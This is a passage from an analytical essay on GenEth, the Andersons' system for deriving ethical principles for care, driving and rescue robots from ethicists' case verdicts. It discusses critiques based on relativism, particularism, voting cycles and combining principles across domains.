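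Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose, and that "not making a choice is itself a choice". For example, they disagree with the Andersons about medication reminders. GenEth's ethicist judged that a robot should not notify an overseer when a patient refuses a drug of small benefit. Hooker and Kim favor notifying, but they require the patient's informed consent in advance if he would lose any privileges as a result.

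Ethicists disagree about this case, so by the Andersons' rule the robot shouldn't decide it. A robot usually avoids a decision by calling a person, but here the two disputed actions are calling a person and doing nothing, so either choice decides the case.

Leaving the case out of the training would not help either. The other three verdicts in the medication session favor notifying, so no case would remain in which a robot should not report a refusal. GenEth's ethicist introduced autonomy as a duty only to make sense of the disputed verdict, and might never have introduced it without that case.

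The restriction makes more sense as advice to people deciding whether to deploy a robot. They can take months, consult patients, and explain to each one what will happen after a refusal, so that any consent is informed, as Hooker and Kim require. Once the robot is in the room, it needs some default, and people have to choose it while they still disagree.

### Relativism

A relativist holds that moral judgments are correct only relative to a society or an individual. The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases. This doesn't answer relativism, because a relativist can accept the agreement and explain it by the ethicists' common culture.

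But GenEth can be useful even if relativism is true. If moral standards belong to societies, the program can help a society state its own standards and find contradictions in them. Care robots might then need one principle in countries where families expect to hear about a refused drug and another in countries where they don't. The Andersons would have to give up the claim that a robot following either principle is ethical without qualification. In 2013, they called for a "revisable consensus", which suggests that they never regarded a principle as final.

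Relativism about individuals is a bigger problem, because residents of the same care home might each want a different principle, and a panel of ethicists would have no special authority over any of them.

### Particularism

Particularists such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy deny that a feature always counts in the same direction. Pleasure usually makes an action better, for instance, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse. Ross's theory doesn't allow such reversals, since a prima facie duty still counts in favor of an action even when another duty outweighs it. GenEth follows Ross within each dilemma type, because it pairs every feature with a duty either to maximize or to minimize it.

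Suppose a care robot has a duty to maximize interaction, and a resident whose wife has just died wants to be alone. Visiting him scores 1 on interaction and staying away scores −1, but staying away is preferable. GenEth would prompt the ethicist for another feature, and the obvious choice is respect for autonomy. The program would then treat company as a benefit outweighed by the man's wishes, whereas a particularist would say that unwanted company isn't a benefit.

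Both descriptions lead to the same decision about whether to visit, but they can differ about how long to stay. If a short visit and a long one score the same on autonomy, no principle in GenEth's format can rank the short visit strictly above the long one, because the long one scores higher on interaction. The ethicist could solve this by scoring the long visit lower on autonomy, or by replacing the interaction feature with "wanted interaction".

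A similar repair can be made for almost any example, so particularism doesn't prevent GenEth from matching an ethicist's verdicts. The drawback is that the repair moves moral judgment from the principle into the scores. For example, a clause about wanted interaction is easy to read, but someone still has to decide what the resident wants.

One alternative is to learn from cases without producing a principle. Marcello Guarini, whose work Anderson and Anderson regard as a form of casuistry, used a neural network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die by their motives and consequences. Such a network can count the same feature in favor of an action in one case and against an action in another, but it doesn't provide a clause that an ethicist can read and reject.

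### Whether intuitions need an argument behind them

In their Philosophy Now article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons object to Ross's advice to follow intuition when duties conflict, because people may have different intuitions or none at all. GenEth still uses ethicists' intuitions, but only about cases, and it infers the rule from those judgments.

Hooker and Kim don't think this is enough. They accept that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning but deny that it is an argument. They also cite research in which morally irrelevant cues changed people's intuitions. They point out that engineers build driverless cars largely because human drivers make mistakes, and argue that if human moral intuition is also unreliable, machines shouldn't depend on it.

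The comparison with driving is not very close. Drivers cause accidents when they are tired or distracted, while an ethicist using GenEth has time to reconsider each verdict, and the program checks for some contradictions. Susan Anderson agrees that machines shouldn't copy ordinary human behavior, and she has long objected to AI researchers who want them to.

Hooker and Kim also claim that professional ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's. They admit in a footnote that their evidence is indirect. They cite a review of whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, and infer from it that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. But someone can judge ethical questions well and still fail to act on those judgments.

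They propose instead to derive rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. Under their generalization principle, a person must be able to believe rationally that the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. In one example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. His plan fails the test because if every ambulance driver used the siren whenever it was important to be on time, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it.

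The result depends on how someone describes the driver's reasons. If his reasons are that he is late for his boss and traffic is heavy, the plan passes, because those circumstances are rare. Hooker and Kim rule out this description by requiring the most general account of the driver's actual reasoning, which a person has to supply. They regard this as a judgment of fact, but it has much the same role as the choice of features in GenEth, since the person who describes the case can determine the verdict. Their method at least gives a reason for each verdict that others can examine. GenEth records which action an ethicist preferred and on which features, but not why those features should prevail.

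### Using the public's judgments instead

MIT's Moral Machine project collected judgments from the public rather than from ethicists. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says discussions with Edmond Awad, one of the project's researchers, persuaded her that public opinion has a place too.

She starts from the premise that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who are often tired, distracted or impaired. People resist the cars partly because they fear what a car will do when a death is unavoidable. If the public voted on what a car should do in such cases and manufacturers adopted the majority's view, probably separately in each society, people might accept the cars and fewer would die.

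This argument gives a reason to follow the majority without showing that the majority is right. It therefore avoids an objection that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker raise in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates human values, from "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine to independent moral standards. Imitation, they object, risks the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what people ought to do from facts about what they do or think. Susan Anderson doesn't make this inference, because her standard is the reduction of harm. In her argument, the vote serves only to reduce harm by making people more willing to accept the cars.

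She also revises the Andersons' earlier position that machines shouldn't act autonomously in domains with life-and-death decisions. She considers the two views consistent because people would write the cars' rules and remain accountable for them. But people also supply the cases behind every GenEth principle. If human authorship is enough to permit autonomous action, the earlier restriction never excluded anything the Andersons had built. The two approaches may differ in that voters would decide specific scenarios in advance, while GenEth's principles extend to situations nobody has considered.

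The Andersons' own examples didn't fit the earlier restriction very well either. In one of the driving cases, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Their 2014 paper also lists search and rescue among the domains that "might be considered less ethically sensitive", although a rescue robot's choices could easily determine who lives.

GenEth could learn from public votes without any change to its format, since it only needs a verdict for each case. But majorities can produce a problem that no individual voter has. In an invented example, a rescue robot can go to the largest group of trapped people, to the person in most urgent danger, or to someone it is almost certain to reach. The scores are:

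| Action | People helped | Urgency | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Most urgent | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surest rescue | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Three voters each have a consistent ranking. The first prefers the largest group, then the most urgent person, then the surest rescue. The second ranks them most urgent, surest, largest, and the third ranks them surest, largest, most urgent. By two votes to one, the largest group beats the most urgent person, the most urgent person beats the surest rescue, and the surest rescue beats the largest group.

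GenEth's published checks would not detect that the robot has no best choice. The preferable action in each pair does better on one duty, and no two cases are identical. A principle with three clauses, each requiring a differential of at least 2 on a different duty, is complete and consistent with all three verdicts. But it ranks the actions in a circle, so each one loses to another.

The same thing can happen with a majority of ethicists. It can't happen if everyone agrees on every pair and each person's ranking is consistent, because the verdicts then follow their shared ranking. Requiring unanimity therefore has a practical advantage over requiring a majority, although it leaves GenEth with fewer cases.

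Developers of language models also have to decide whose moral judgments to use. In 2021, Michael Anderson thought that deep learning had little to offer ethics, because it needs a great deal of data and ethics has very little. Language models have since learned to give moral verdicts from ordinary text despite the shortage of agreed cases, but people still have to choose a standard for those verdicts. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, defend an approach based on intuitions even though they think consensus is hard to reach in a diverse, democratic society. The Andersons make the use of intuitions depend on agreement, and anyone who drops that condition has to decide whose intuitions prevail in a dispute.

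### What is general in GenEth

The word "general" in GenEth's full name, "a general ethical dilemma analyzer", describes the program, not its principles. GenEth uses the same format for features, duties, cases and clauses, the same learning procedure and the same contradiction checks for every dilemma. But it starts each new dilemma type with no features, scales, cases or principle. Anderson and Anderson presented this as an advantage in 2013 because it lets ethicists tailor the principle to the domain.

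The 2014 test covered four dilemma types:

| Dilemma type | Choice | Duties | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminding | Notify an overseer of a refusal, or not | Harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction | 4 |
| Treatment reconsideration | Try again to change a patient's mind, or accept the refusal | Nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy | 4 |
| Assisted driving | Take control, or leave the driver in control | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed, imminent harm | 6 |
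| Search and rescue | Not printed in the 2014 paper | Not printed in the 2014 paper | 3 |

In the treatment dilemma, a health worker may not want to upset a competent patient by challenging his refusal of treatment, but may also worry about his reasons. Under the 2006 principle, any violation of nonmaleficence justifies challenging a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, but a violation of beneficence does so only if it is severe. Susan Anderson argues in the interview that this difference supports Ross's view that avoiding harm should carry more weight than doing good.

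The four training cases from 2006 don't require that conclusion. Another rule gives the two duties equal weight and still reproduces all four verdicts. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if the differentials on harm and benefit add up to at least 4. The sum is 2 + 2 for the chemotherapy patient in denial and 0 + 4 for the patient who refuses safe surgery out of resignation, so the health worker should challenge both. It is 0 + 2 for the patient who refuses a drug that only eases a virus, so the health worker should accept his decision. The man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds is fully autonomous, so the rule doesn't apply to him.

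The two rules differ when a patient would suffer some harm but lose no other benefit. The project's ethicist later agreed with the learned rule on that case, which supports Ross's view. But this is one ethicist's judgment about one kind of case, in the domain the panel found most contested.

The 2014 paper reports that the panel's consensus was particularly clear in the search and rescue domain. But it doesn't include the three training cases or the principle, so readers can't judge whether the cases were hard enough for agreement to be impressive.

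Four dilemma types are decent evidence that the format is flexible, especially since driving has little in common with medicine. But the Andersons chose all four, and each offers a choice between two actions. A harder test would be a domain where the main question is how much to do, such as how often to check on a resident.

### When two dilemmas arise at once

A robot can't simply combine principles from two GenEth sessions. Each session used the smallest scale that separated its cases, so scores have no fixed meaning outside the dilemma type in which an ethicist assigned them. For example, when a patient will come to harm without a drug, notifying the overseer has differentials of 2 on harm and −2 on autonomy. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, taking control has the same differentials on the driving dilemma's versions of those duties.

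Suppose a manufacturer adds medication reminders to an assisted-driving car, and a driver refuses to pull over and take a pill. If the medication scores carry over, missing the pill would be rated as harmful as running someone over, and taking the wheel would be rated as no greater a violation of his autonomy than messaging a nurse. The driving principle accepts any action that is at least one degree better on harm, so the car would be justified in seizing control to make him take the pill.

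The robot could choose one principle for each situation, but it would need another rule to decide which one applies, and GenEth has no cases to learn that rule from. Designers could instead put both sets of duties on a common scale and ask ethicists to judge new cases that cross the two domains. If a feature counts in opposite directions in the two domains, a machine that did both jobs would need two separate features. Going faster, for example, is a violation for a speeding car but might be a duty for a rescue robot.

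The Andersons give each robot one principle that covers everything it does. The eldercare robot's principle ranks charging, reminding and notifying together. They also imagine a more capable robot, EthEl, that interrupts its rounds when a resident in distress asks for a nurse, then returns to offering drinks and fetching books. To do this, EthEl must compare a duty to maintain itself with its duties to the residents. The medication principle in the same paper contains no duty of self-maintenance, so it could not produce this behavior.

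A single principle solves the problem of scale, but it requires far more cases. Every pair of actions that could compete may be a new dilemma, and ethicists have to agree about enough of these dilemmas. They may agree that a robot should remind patients to take their drugs and check on patients who haven't moved, but disagree about which it should do first.

In the 2021 interview, the Andersons' interviewers also raise the concern that a robot with a finite set of principles might not recognize every ethically significant situation. Susan Anderson replies that it doesn't have to, since it should evaluate every action, however trivial, by its principle. This answers only part of the problem, because the robot could evaluate every action and still miss an ethically significant fact. If a visitor takes money from a resident's drawer and none of the robot's features concerns theft, reporting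 him and ignoring him might receive the same scores.

Michael Anderson replies that people have finite capacities too, and that the list of relevant features is probably finite. He adds that a utilitarian might use only one feature, net good, but that a finer division helps explain decisions. A single universal feature would apply in any domain, but using it would mean returning to the theory the Andersons rejected at the start.

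### Reception and use

Hooker and Kim, who criticize the Andersons' method, write that nobody has done more than the Andersons to develop machine ethics, and credit them with showing that principles are a better basis for it than cases alone. The 2018 survey by Yu and colleagues groups GenEth with the Moral Machine as a way of exploring dilemmas. That seems fair, since GenEth's most convincing results are the disagreements and missing features it reveals.

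The published applications of GenEth all seem to involve the Andersons. Berenz and Liao each worked with them on the eldercare robot. Awad, Liao and both Andersons wrote *An Approach for Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion to Guide Public Policy* (2020), which proposes a way for the public to help form principles. No independent group appears to have published a principle it developed with the program.

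GenEth's output depends so much on the person using it that it remains unclear whether different ethicists would produce principles that agree. To test this, two groups of ethicists could work independently from the same description of a dilemma, each building its own features, scales and principle. Researchers could then compare the two principles' verdicts on new cases. If the verdicts mostly matched despite different features, the choice of features would matter less than the medication session suggests. If they often conflicted, a consensus on the original cases would not be enough to determine how a robot should behave.
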